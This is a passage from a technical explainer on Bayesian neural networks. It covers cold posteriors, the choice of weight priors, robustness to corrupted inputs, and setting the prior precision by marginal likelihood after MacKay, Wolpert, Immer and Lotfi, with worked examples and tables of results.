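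$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}$$

This is 55% at T = 0.1 and 99% at T = 0.001. These figures are only a rough guide, because a real network's prior is not uniform and makes the predictions for different images depend on each other. But they show how an ordinary posterior can give too little probability to labels that are almost always right. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) supports this view by proving that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting.

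#### The prior itself

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin et al., 2021) found that the weights of networks trained with SGD don't look like independent Gaussian draws. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and in convolutional networks, weights at neighbouring positions were correlated. Priors with these features improved classification in Bayesian networks, but they didn't always reduce the cold posterior effect. Heavy-tailed priors reduced it in fully connected networks, while correlated priors slightly increased it in ResNets. Kapoor and colleagues add that the cold posterior effect in the fully connected networks was small to begin with, about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on images of clothes.

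Marek and colleagues instead looked for a prior that would make cooling unnecessary. They multiplied the Gaussian prior by a term that depends on the network's predicted class probabilities $\hat y_k$ for each training image. The logarithm of this term is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C}(\alpha-1)\max\big(\log\hat y_k,\,v\big)$$

With α below 1, the term favours predictions in which some classes have very small probabilities. Without the cutoff $v$, for example −10, the density would grow without limit as a probability approached zero, and the posterior would not integrate to one. The term uses the training images but not their labels, so it still counts as a prior. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation and T = 1, lowering α from 1 raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 89% to almost 94%, close to that of a cold posterior.

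Sampling with this prior is hard because it favours confident predictions whether or not they are correct. A randomly initialised network can therefore become more confident in its mistakes. Below α = 0.8, sampling from a random start gave only 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, so Marek and colleagues had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly. The prior can also give an undecided prediction a higher density than a confident one. In one setting, the density is about 300 times higher when two classes have almost 50% each and the third is near zero than when one class has 99% and the other two have 0.5% each.

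They also found a prior that mimics a cold likelihood more directly. It is proportional to the highest predicted probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. If the network's top class is the correct one, multiplying by the ordinary likelihood gives

$$\hat y_y^{\,1/T-1}\cdot\hat y_y=\hat y_y^{\,1/T}$$

which is exactly the tempered likelihood. Gradient-based samplers get stuck in this prior's many local maxima, so it has no practical use. But it does show that a cold posterior can approximate an ordinary posterior under a different prior, one that expects clean labels on the training images.

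These explanations can all be partly right. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of its three candidate causes alone. For CIFAR-10, the evidence is strongest for augmentation, since turning it off removed the effect. The Gaussian prior is at fault mainly in a limited sense. Neither it nor the usual likelihood encodes that the training labels are reliable, and changing λ can't add that information.

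### Corrupted images

The case against the Gaussian prior is much stronger when test images differ from training images. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. HMC's average accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 71.0% for a single SGD network, 77.0% for a deep ensemble and 78.8% for SGLD. HMC had led SGD by six points on clean images. It fell behind SGD at high intensities, and its accuracy on the most strongly pixelated images was 44%, compared with 69% for SGD.

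#### Inputs that never vary in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data can't determine. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black (zero) in every image. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels don't affect the likelihood, so under an independent prior their MAP estimate is zero, while their posterior samples follow the prior.

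Now suppose that a test image has noise in 100 of these pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. With λ = 1, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\times0.3^2\times1}=3$$

to the input of every first-layer unit in a posterior sample. In the MAP network it adds nothing. Averaging over samples doesn't cancel the disturbance, because the network is nonlinear. If a ReLU unit's input was 0 before the noise, its average output afterwards is about 1.2.

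The problem doesn't require black pixels. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same value in every training image. Their contribution to a unit is

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

The second term is zero throughout training, so the data give no information about $w_1-w_2$. This difference is zero in the MAP estimate, but in posterior samples it follows the prior. At test time, noise makes the pixels differ, and the second term adds a random signal in the posterior samples. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the general version for any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data, and a corresponding result for convolutional layers, where the relevant inputs are small patches of the image.

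Their experiments fit this account. On MNIST, they projected the first-layer weights onto directions in which the images hardly vary. Along these directions, the posterior samples matched the prior and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of lowest variance damaged the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network, while noise along the 50 directions of highest variance affected both similarly. Bayesian networks were also most robust to shifts, rotations and rescaling, which tend to preserve the relations between neighbouring pixels.

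#### Why approximate methods do better

Deep ensembles are protected because they average MAP estimates, which all have weights near zero in these directions. This protection requires weight decay, since without it the undetermined weights would stay at their random starting values. With the earlier example's decay rate, these weights halve about every 35 passes through the data, so about 2% of the starting value would be left after 200 passes at a constant learning rate.

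Sampling methods that approximated the posterior better were sometimes less robust. On corrupted images, the two SGLD variants with a cyclical learning rate agreed with HMC's predictions more often than plain SGLD did, but were less accurate (76.4% and 73.4% against 78.8%). A good score on corrupted images may therefore be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

The prior spread in undetermined directions that causes this harm also, as described earlier, keeps a Bayesian network from becoming almost certain about inputs far from its training data. That uncertainty is useful if the unfamiliar input is a new kind of object. If the input is a familiar object with added noise, it is better to ignore the unfamiliar part, as the MAP network does.

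#### Remedies

A larger λ narrows the prior and reduces the disturbance. In the example with 100 pixels, λ = 100 would cut it from 3 to 0.3, but would also shrink the weights that the network needs. When Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior scale on noisy MNIST digits, they couldn't close the gap to SGD at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap by concentrating the posterior near the MAP estimate. In the later study, a temperature of 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but hurt under other corruptions, and made little difference on average. A heavy-tailed Laplace prior didn't solve the problem either, because the posterior still equals the prior in undetermined directions, whatever the prior's shape.

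Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore made the prior narrow only where the inputs don't vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, their prior for the weights into each first-layer unit is

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\,\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I)$$

with a scale α and a tiny ε. A direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$ gets prior variance $\alpha s^2+\varepsilon$, so a direction that never varies gets only ε. This improved robustness for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles. It was not a complete fix. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP, and a convolutional network on MNIST gained little until the researchers designed a second prior for it.

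### Does a different shape help on ordinary data?

Replacing the Gaussian prior tends to change performance little on test data that resemble the training data. Izmailov and colleagues compared three priors on the film reviews, using 80 HMC samples for each. Accuracy was 86.9% for a logistic prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, 86.6% for a Gaussian and 86.3% for a mixture of two Gaussians. The NLLs, in the same order, were 0.304, 0.311 and 0.317. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that architecture matters far more than the distribution of the weights.

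Theory gives a reason to consider heavy tails anyway. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that, with heavy-tailed priors on the weights, the posterior converges to the true function at the best rate any method can guarantee. The proofs use a likelihood raised to a power below 1, which makes the posterior slightly warm, so they don't explain why cold posteriors work.

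A prior can also describe functions directly. Tran and colleagues adjust the weight distribution until the network's random functions resemble draws from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose smoothness the user can set. This avoids the nearly flat functions they found with standard Gaussian weights in deep tanh networks. The priors of Marek and colleagues also describe functions, but only through the network's confidence on the training images.

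#### Gaussian priors in overparameterised networks

Recent work defends the plain Gaussian prior for networks with many more weights than the task needs. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, start with a network that multiplies its input by $\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_mb_m$, where $M$ is the number of hidden units. Suppose the data fix this sum at β. With one unit, $a_1b_1=\beta$, so the two weights are strongly dependent and their joint distribution is butterfly-shaped. As $M$ grows, each weight's distribution approaches the prior, and the covariance between $a_m$ and $b_m$, which is β/M, shrinks. For β = 1 and 100 units, it is 0.01.

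They also prove a balance between the layers of a ReLU network without biases. Let $W_l$ be the weights of layer $l$ and $d_l$ their number. Under the prior, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_l\rVert^2$ equals $d_l$. Under the posterior,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_l\rVert^2-d_l$$

is the same for every layer. A shift of 50 would be half of the prior value in a layer of 100 weights but only 0.5% in a layer of 10,000, so the average squared weight in large layers can stay close to the prior even when the data have a strong effect on small ones.

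To check how well posteriors match this description, Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples for networks with four hidden layers on small data sets. The weights in the middle layers closely followed the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often had quite different distributions. The weights were also substantially correlated, so the networks had not ignored the data the way some variational approximations do. In two further tests, the predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, which suggests that a moderate number is enough.

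Sommer and Rügamer cite this work in their defence of the Gaussian prior, but they co-wrote it, so it is not independent support. They also argue that several recent Bayesian networks with simple Gaussian priors have predicted very well, which is true on ordinary test data.

A posterior that stays close to the prior can affect predictions on corrupted images even where it doesn't affect those on the training data. Kobialka and colleagues look for directions in weight space that leave the training predictions unchanged, and they include two kinds. Shifting weight between duplicate hidden units changes no prediction on any input, so a wide prior there is harmless. Changing the weights of a pixel that is black in every training image, however, alters the predictions for noisy images. Extra hidden units add directions of the first kind and make the posterior easier to sample, but they don't narrow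 the prior along the second.

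## How can the training data set the prior precision?

The usual way to choose λ is to train several networks with different amounts of weight decay and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. This takes one training run per value and removes examples from the training set. MacKay's method from the early 1990s averages over the weights and picks the λ that makes the training targets most probable, so it needs no held-out data.

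### Why fitting λ together with the weights fails

It may seem simpler to treat λ as one more parameter and let the optimiser fit it. The ordinary penalised loss can't do this, because the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ is smallest at λ = 0. That loss omits the prior's normalising constant, which matters once λ varies. Including it, the negative logarithm of the joint density of the data and the weights is, up to a constant,

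$$J(w,\lambda)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2-\frac{D}{2}\ln\lambda$$

The last term keeps λ away from zero, but nothing now limits λ from above. If every weight is zero, the penalty vanishes at any λ and the loss stays finite, while $\frac{D}{2}\ln\lambda$ grows without limit as λ increases. The joint density therefore keeps rising as the weights go to zero and the prior narrows around them, so it has no maximum.

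This problem affects hierarchical models in general. *Posteriors with unbounded densities*, part of the manual for the sampling program Stan, notes that a posterior density that grows without bound has no mode. In the forum thread *Simple latent Poisson time series model*, a Stan user reported an example in which an optimiser pushed a scale parameter down to about $9\times10^{-20}$, while sampling kept it well away from zero.

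The optimiser sometimes stops at a local optimum before this happens. For fixed weights, the best λ is $D/\lVert w\rVert^2$. For fixed λ, the best weight in the four-point example is $8/(4+\lambda)$. Alternating between the two from λ = 25 settles at λ = 0.29 and $w$ = 1.87, which looks reasonable. Starting from λ = 100, the next values of λ are 169 and 468, and it grows without limit. If the model also has weights that don't affect the output, their best value is zero, but each still counts towards $D$. With five or more weights in total, the local optimum disappears and λ goes to infinity from every starting point.

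Jointly optimising the weights and λ fails in the opposite direction if the weights are rescaled. Xu, Majumder and Reich (2022) warn in *SPQR*, a paper on software for predicting whole distributions, that joint optimisation gives no sensible result. They write each weight as a prior standard deviation times a standardised weight $z$ and optimise both, which removes the term $-\frac{D}{2}\ln\lambda$. But raising the standard deviation and shrinking $z$ to match leaves the network unchanged and lowers the penalty on $z$, so with a flat prior on the standard deviation, the best λ is zero. Xu and colleagues prevent this by putting an inverse-Gamma prior on the standard deviation, but the answer then depends on that prior.

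### The probability of the data at each λ

The marginal likelihood avoids the problem because it averages over the weights instead of maximising over them. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, which credits the framework to Gull and Skilling, uses the Laplace approximation. With $C$ the curvature matrix of the summed loss at the MAP estimate, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\ln p(\mathcal{D}\mid\lambda)\approx-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w_{\text{MAP}})-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2+\frac{D}{2}\ln\lambda-\frac12\ln\det(C+\lambda I)$$

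The first three terms are $-J$ at the MAP estimate. The fourth comes from the averaging, and it cancels the runaway growth of the third. If $h_1,\dots,h_D$ are the eigenvalues of $C$, the third and fourth terms add up to

$$-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{D}\ln\left(1+\frac{h_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

The formula thus has three parts:

- The fit term is the log-likelihood at the MAP estimate, and it is higher when the network fits the data better.
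- The size term, $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2$, is higher when the weights are small compared with the prior's standard deviation.
- The width term is the sum above. In direction $i$, the posterior is narrower than the prior by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda/(h_i+\lambda)}$, and the sum is the logarithm of the product of these factors. It is low when the prior is much wider than the posterior, because most of the prior's probability then lies on weights that fit badly. A direction with no curvature adds nothing.

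MacKay calls the exponential of the last two parts the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations, because it penalises a model for being more flexible than the data require. In the four-point example, the formula is exact:

| λ | MAP weight | Fit | Size | Width | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | −10.62 | −0.95 | −0.07 | −11.65 |
| 1 | 1.60 | −5.00 | −1.28 | −0.80 | −7.08 |
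| 4/15 | 1.875 | −4.71 | −0.47 | −1.39 | −6.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.995 | −4.68 | −0.02 | −3.00 | −7.69 |

At λ = 25 the prior keeps the weight too close to zero to fit the targets. At λ = 0.01 the fit is almost perfect, but the prior spreads its probability over weights as large as 10 or 20 in magnitude, most of which fit the data poorly. The marginal likelihood is largest at λ = 4/15.

The best-fitting weight is 2, the average target. Under the model, this estimate has variance 1/λ + 1/4, where 1/λ is the prior variance of the true weight and 1/4 is the variance from averaging four noisy targets. The observed value of 2 is most probable when the total variance equals 2² = 4, so 1/λ = 3.75 and λ = 4/15.

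If the targets had averaged 0.4, the square of that average would be 0.16, less than the 0.25 expected from noise alone. The best λ would then be infinite, making the weight zero. Unlike in joint fitting, this happens only when the data give too little evidence that the weight differs from zero. *Revisiting Bayesian Variable Selection via Optimization* (2026) gives each weight its own precision and uses this effect to select variables. *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) also gives each training example its own noise variance, so noisy examples count for less.

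### The effective number of parameters

To find the best λ without a grid, set the derivative of the log marginal likelihood to zero. The MAP weights also change with λ, but they already minimise the penalised loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on it. If the curvature does not change with λ, this leaves

$$-\frac12\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2+\frac{D}{2\lambda}-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{h_i+\lambda}=0$$

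Multiplying by 2λ and rearranging gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2},\qquad\gamma=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}$$

MacKay interprets γ as the number of parameters that the data determine well. A direction counts as almost 1 if its curvature is far above λ, as a half if its curvature equals λ, and as almost 0 if its curvature is far below λ. The formula is therefore an ordinary variance estimate, the sum of squared weights divided by the number of well-determined parameters. It is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but for a neural network the derivation ignores the fact that the curvature changes with λ.

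The joint fit used $D$ where this formula has γ. In the four-point example, γ = 4/(4 + λ), and the update replaces λ with (4 + λ)/16. Starting from λ = 100, repeated updates give 6.5, then 0.66, then 0.29, and they converge to 4/15 from any starting value. At that point γ ≈ 0.94 and $w$ = 1.875, so γ/$w$² = 4/15. Adding weights that have no effect on the output leaves γ and λ unchanged. In the earlier illustration with a million weights, where the true precision was 25, dividing $D$ by the squared norm of the MAP weights gave 400, whereas dividing γ by the same squared norm gives 40.

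MacKay uses a similar condition to set the noise variance σ² in regression, dividing the sum of squared errors by N − γ instead of N because each well-determined parameter also fits some of the noise. In the four-point example, solving both conditions together gives σ² = 0.67, λ = 0.26 and $w$ = 1.92. The maximum-likelihood estimate of σ² is 0.5.

#### The same λ from posterior samples

Another way to write the condition uses the whole posterior instead of its mode. In MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, there is a proof that at the best λ,

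$$\lambda=\frac{D}{\mathbb{E}\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where the average is over the Gaussian posterior. In the four-point example, the average squared weight is 1.875² + 0.234 = 3.75, and 1/3.75 = 4/15. It is correct to count all $D$ weights here, because posterior samples, unlike the MAP weights, keep the prior's spread in the undetermined directions.

Variational inference leads to the same formula. Maximising the ELBO over λ gives $D / \sum_i(m_i^2+\sigma_i^2)$, where the denominator is the average squared norm of the weights under the fitted Gaussian. If that Gaussian is too narrow, λ comes out too large, which may partly explain why Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they tried to set hyperparameters from the variational bound.

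#### How precisely the data determine λ

MacKay shows that the standard deviation of ln λ is about $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$ if few directions have curvature close to λ. For γ = 0.94 the standard deviation is 1.5, so the four points determine λ only to within a factor of about 4. For γ = 10,000, the factor is 1.014.

*Bayesian Interpolation* fits a curve made of 60 bump-shaped functions. The best λ was 2.5, with an interval of 1.3 to 5.0. MacKay also measured the error on two test sets, each more than twice as large as the fitted data. The λ with the lowest error varied more between them than this interval suggests, because of noise in the test sets.

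### Integrating λ out instead

A Bayesian who doesn't know λ would normally give it a prior and average over it. For the Gaussian prior, the convenient choice is a Gamma distribution, with density proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. The integral over λ then has a closed form:

$$p(w)\propto\left(b+\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2\right)^{-(a+D/2)}$$

This is a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Buntine and Weigend, and later Wolpert, proposed using the resulting posterior directly, with no λ left to choose. MAP training under this prior amounts to weight decay with a strength that changes with the size of the weights:

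$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{D+2a}{\lVert w\rVert^2+2b}$$

With the same Gamma prior on λ, maximising the marginal likelihood times the prior over ln λ gives $\lambda=(\gamma+2a)/(\lVert w\rVert^2+2b)$. Integrating λ out gives the same expression with $D$ in place of γ. In the four-point example with $a=b=1$, integrating λ out gives λ = 0.60 and optimising it gives 0.57. Adding 999 weights that have no effect on the output leaves the optimised value at 0.57, but integrating λ out then gives 501 and shrinks the useful weight from 1.74 to 0.016.

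#### Wolpert's objections

Wolpert, in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, argued that integrating over λ is exact, has a closed form and does not need repeating for every new data set, whereas MacKay's method is an approximation that takes more work. With the flat prior on λ that MacKay had used, the exact posterior is highest at $w=0$. Wolpert called this "a silly answer" and blamed a poor choice of prior, but it was the correct mode for that prior. Measured against that mode, any nonzero weights in MacKay's solution were approximation error.

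Wolpert also objected to MacKay's description of the method as comparing priors in the light of the data. Once the prior for λ is chosen, the integrated prior on the weights does not depend on the data. Maximising over λ replaces it with a data-dependent approximation. Wolpert proved that no single Gaussian can equal the integrated prior unless the prior for λ puts all its probability on one value.

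The last objection was about the experimental evidence. In the test with the bump-shaped functions, the test error was almost the same for λ values across three orders of magnitude, so a good result at λ = 2.5 proved little. In MacKay's neural network experiments, the marginal likelihood at first did not track the test error, and MacKay changed the model after looking at the test set. Wolpert replied that MacKay should have used a validation set for this, and that one could then choose λ by cross-validation and skip the marginal likelihood.

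#### MacKay's reply

MacKay agreed that integrating over everything is ideal, and *Bayesian Interpolation* had already described using the single best λ as an approximation to this. He and Wolpert disagreed about which variables to integrate over, because exact integration over all the weights of a large network is infeasible. Wolpert's method integrates over λ and then maximises over the weights, while MacKay's approximately integrates over the weights and then maximises over λ. MacKay advised integrating over as many variables as possible, which favours his method because a network has far more weights than precisions.

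The example in *Hyperparameters* makes the difference concrete. Four objects have measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with noise variance 1, and the true values come from a Gaussian of unknown precision λ. A second version adds four objects that nobody has measured. The table shows the estimate for the first object:

| | λ | Estimate | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects, λ optimised | 0.124 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
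| Four objects, λ integrated out | 0.145 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Eight objects, λ optimised | 0.124 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Eight objects, λ integrated out | 79.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The unmeasured objects provide no information, so they shouldn't affect the estimates for the others. But when λ is integrated out, they pull the mode almost to zero and make the error bar far too small. As with other modes in many dimensions, the density there is high, but the high-density region has little volume. MacKay compares two Gaussian distributions over 1,000 weights whose standard deviations differ by 1%. Typical samples from the two are nearly the same size, but the narrower distribution has a peak about 20,000 times higher.

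MacKay also worked out when optimising λ is safe. For a linear model whose posterior for λ has a single sharp peak, fixing λ at the peak changes the mean and variance of almost any prediction by a relative amount that shrinks as γ grows. For predictions that depend on the overall size of the fitted weights, however, the variance can be too small. MacKay suggests that γ as small as 3 is often enough. The journal version, *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (MacKay, 1999), reaches the same conclusion.

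MacKay's reply settles which Gaussian approximation to use for neural networks with many undetermined weights. It does not answer Wolpert's complaint about weak tests, and it shows no problem with integrating λ out when the weights are sampled instead of maximised. Xu and colleagues, following Neal, integrate λ out this way with a sampler that alternates between the weights and λ, like that of Tran and colleagues. The draws for λ depend on the squared norm of the sampled weights, so undetermined weights contribute their full spread.

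### Adjusting λ during training

MacKay's original procedure trained a network, updated λ once and trained again, which takes too much computation for large networks. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, instead update λ during a single training run, with a separate precision $\lambda_l$ for each layer:

1. Start with every $\lambda_l$ at 1 and train for some epochs on the ordinary MAP objective.
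2. Make one pass over the training data to compute the curvature at the current weights.
3. Hold the weights and the curvature fixed, and take many gradient steps on the precisions to raise the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood.
4. Return to step 1 with the new precisions.

The gradient in step 3 follows from MacKay's derivation. For layer $l$,

$$\frac{\partial\ln p(\mathcal{D}\mid\lambda)}{\partial\ln\lambda_l}\approx\frac12\left(\gamma_l-\lambda_l\lVert w_l\rVert^2\right)$$

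where $\gamma_l$ is the effective number of parameters in the layer. The gradient is zero exactly when MacKay's condition holds for that layer. Each step is quick because the curvature's eigenvalues don't need recomputing. In the image experiments, Immer and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and took 100 steps on the precisions after every tenth epoch. The method handled up to about 400 hyperparameters at once. MacKay had earlier listed this as an advantage over cross-validation, along with using all the data for training, tuning during training and having an objective free of validation noise.

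The curvature has to be approximated. Immer and colleagues used the full Gauss-Newton matrix for small networks and its Kronecker-factored or diagonal version for larger ones. They also tried the empirical Fisher, which replaces the curvature with sums of squared gradients and takes less computation when there are many classes.

#### Two details that matter

Kronecker-factored methods often use damping, which adds $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to each factor instead of adding λ to the product. If the factors have eigenvalues $a_i$ and $b_j$, the precision becomes $(a_i+\sqrt\lambda)(b_j+\sqrt\lambda)$ instead of $a_ib_j+\lambda$. For $a_i$ = 100, $b_j$ = 0.01 and λ = 1, the damped precision is 102 instead of 2. Using the damped version to set λ lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 76.4% and raised the NLL of a fully connected network on MNIST from 0.053 to 0.141.

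The Laplace formula also assumes that the weights are at the MAP estimate, which isn't true during training. The exact expansion has an extra term that depends on the remaining gradient. Immer and colleagues found that including this term did not help. They think this is because it amounts to taking a full Newton step, which typically diverges in neural networks. They drop the term and treat the current weights as the MAP estimate. On a small regression problem, runs from three very different starting precisions all reached the value that a grid search found.

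Some methods choose the prior precision λ only after training. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) does this for the last layer and keeps the trained weights. This avoids retraining, but the weights are then only approximately the MAP estimate for the chosen λ. The method puts a flat prior on the intercept, so the marginal likelihood is defined only up to a factor. That factor doesn't depend on λ, so the marginal likelihood can still be used to compare values of λ.

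### Results against cross-validation

Immer and colleagues tested the method on eight small regression data sets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They took the cross-validated results from an earlier paper, which had used a tenth of the training data for validation. The table shows test NLL:

| Data set | MAP, cross-validated | Laplace, cross-validated | MAP, full Gauss-Newton | MAP, Kronecker-factored |
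|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.71 | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Concrete | 3.17 | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Energy | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Kin8nm | −1.09 | −1.23 | −1.14 | −1.13 |
| Naval | −5.75 | −6.40 | −6.93 | −6.88 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Yacht | 2.30 | 1.01 | 5.89 | 1.48 |

The two right-hand columns use λ from the marginal likelihood and a single network for prediction. The Kronecker-factored version beat the cross-validated single network on all eight data sets, though only barely on Boston. It beat the Laplace approximation, which averages over weights, on four. The full Gauss-Newton version failed on the yacht data, with a standard error of 1.25 across the ten splits. Immer and colleagues used a different training procedure, with 10,000 epochs and the validation examples added to the training data, so the comparison tests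 the whole procedure, not only the choice of λ.

On images, they compared accuracy, with NLL in brackets:

| Data set and network | Cross-validation or earlier settings | Kronecker-factored | Diagonal empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2% (0.061) | 98.4% (0.053) | 97.1% (0.095) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.4% (0.017) | 99.5% (0.016) | 99.5% (0.019) |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.1% (0.347) | 89.8% (0.305) | 85.7% (0.400) |
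| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.4% (0.258) | 92.1% (0.233) | 91.7% (0.233) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4% (0.680) | 80.5% (0.644) | 80.2% (0.600) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83.7% (1.060) | 86.1% (0.595) | 85.8% (0.464) |

The Kronecker-factored version beat the baseline in every row. The diagonal version was worse for fully connected networks but had the best NLL on CIFAR-10. The ResNet had the largest gain in NLL, but its baseline used settings from an earlier paper instead of cross-validation, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The ResNets had no batch normalisation, because it conflicts with a Gaussian prior.

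With data augmentation, the ResNet baseline matched the method's accuracy, but the method had better NLL and ECE. Even without augmentation, the method beat the augmented baseline on both metrics. For the augmented runs, Immer and colleagues followed Osawa and colleagues in multiplying the log-likelihood by five, which raises the curvature and γ and so affects the chosen precision.

With Kronecker factors and precision updates every ten epochs, the method took about twice as long as one ordinary training run. In that time it set a precision for every layer, whereas cross-validation could test only two values of a single λ.

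Immer and colleagues also used the final marginal likelihood to rank about 40 architectures per data set, after tuning each architecture's precisions. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, probably because the marginal likelihood was often higher for much smaller networks than for slightly more accurate ones.

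## Why does the marginal likelihood sometimes choose a bad precision?

Choosing λ by marginal likelihood can go wrong in three ways. The marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, which can differ from how well the trained network predicts new data. The Laplace approximation can misestimate the marginal likelihood, especially if training stopped short of the MAP estimate. The ELBO can be so far below the marginal likelihood that the two peak at very different precisions.

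### What the marginal likelihood measures

By the chain rule of probability, the log marginal likelihood is a sum of one prediction per example:

$$\ln p(\mathcal{D})=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

Each term in the log marginal likelihood is the log probability that the Bayesian average gives to one target, given the targets before it. The early terms depend mostly on the prior, and the late ones resemble predictions on test data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) that the early terms count as much as the late ones, although the finished network uses all the data.

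The four-point example shows the effect:

| Target | λ = 1 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.52 | −5.52 |
| 2 | −1.87 | −1.52 |
| 2 | −1.44 | −1.21 |
| 3 | −2.26 | −1.73 |
| Sum | −7.08 | −9.97 |

With λ = 0.0001, the prior standard deviation is 100, so the first target gets a very low probability. From the second target on, this wide prior gives better predictions than λ = 1. The marginal likelihood is still 18 times higher at λ = 1 because it includes the probability of the first target.

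Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern when estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Above a certain prior variance, increasing the variance further no longer changed the test predictions, but the marginal likelihood kept falling. They also built a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place. This model fitted the data poorly but had a higher marginal likelihood than a well-fitting model with a wide prior.

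In another experiment, they generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then fitted one model with all nine frequencies and one with only three, using λ = 1 for every coefficient. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. The larger model predicted better after about 50 points, but its marginal likelihood overtook the smaller model's only after about 297.

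The cause was a poorly matched prior. The true coefficients of frequency $d$ had a standard deviation of $1/d^2$, so the right precision was 1 for the first frequency and 6,561 for the ninth. With these precisions, the nine-frequency model predicted well at every data size and had a higher marginal likelihood than with λ = 1. Using a single precision for weights of very different sizes can therefore lower the marginal likelihood of a good model.

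#### Leaving out the early terms

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first terms of the sum. This is the same as using part of the data to turn the prior into a posterior, then measuring how well that posterior predicts the rest. On the nine-frequency problem, it ranked the larger model first when conditioned on 85 points.

Dropping the first term in the four-point example leaves −5.56 for λ = 1 and −4.45 for λ = 0.0001, so the wide prior now scores higher. Unlike the full sum, this result depends on the order of the data. If the target 3 came first, λ = 1 would score higher. Averaged over which target comes first, the scores are −4.69 and −4.45, respectively.

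#### Overfitting the prior

Maximising the marginal likelihood can also overfit if the prior has enough adjustable parameters. Suppose that we can adjust the centre of the prior in the four-point example as well as λ. The marginal likelihood is then highest for a prior centred on $w=2$ with infinite precision. This prior gives the maximum-likelihood estimate with no uncertainty, and its marginal likelihood is eleven times higher than that of a prior with a centre of zero and λ = 1.

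Lotfi and colleagues trained a Gaussian process by maximising the marginal likelihood, using a small neural network as its mean function. The network overfitted, and the predictions outside the training range were poor and overconfident. A prior with a fixed centre and a single precision λ can't pick out one solution in this way, so overfitting is mainly a danger with many hyperparameters.

Supporters of the marginal likelihood can point to PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on the test loss that hold with a chosen probability. For bounded losses, one such bound falls steadily as the marginal likelihood rises. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the guarantee requires choosing the prior before seeing the data. Comparing $k$ priors adds $\ln k$ to the KL divergence in the bound, and a continuous search over λ removes the guarantee. For a single λ, this seems to matter little in practice,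 since searching a grid of 1,000 values would add only 6.9.

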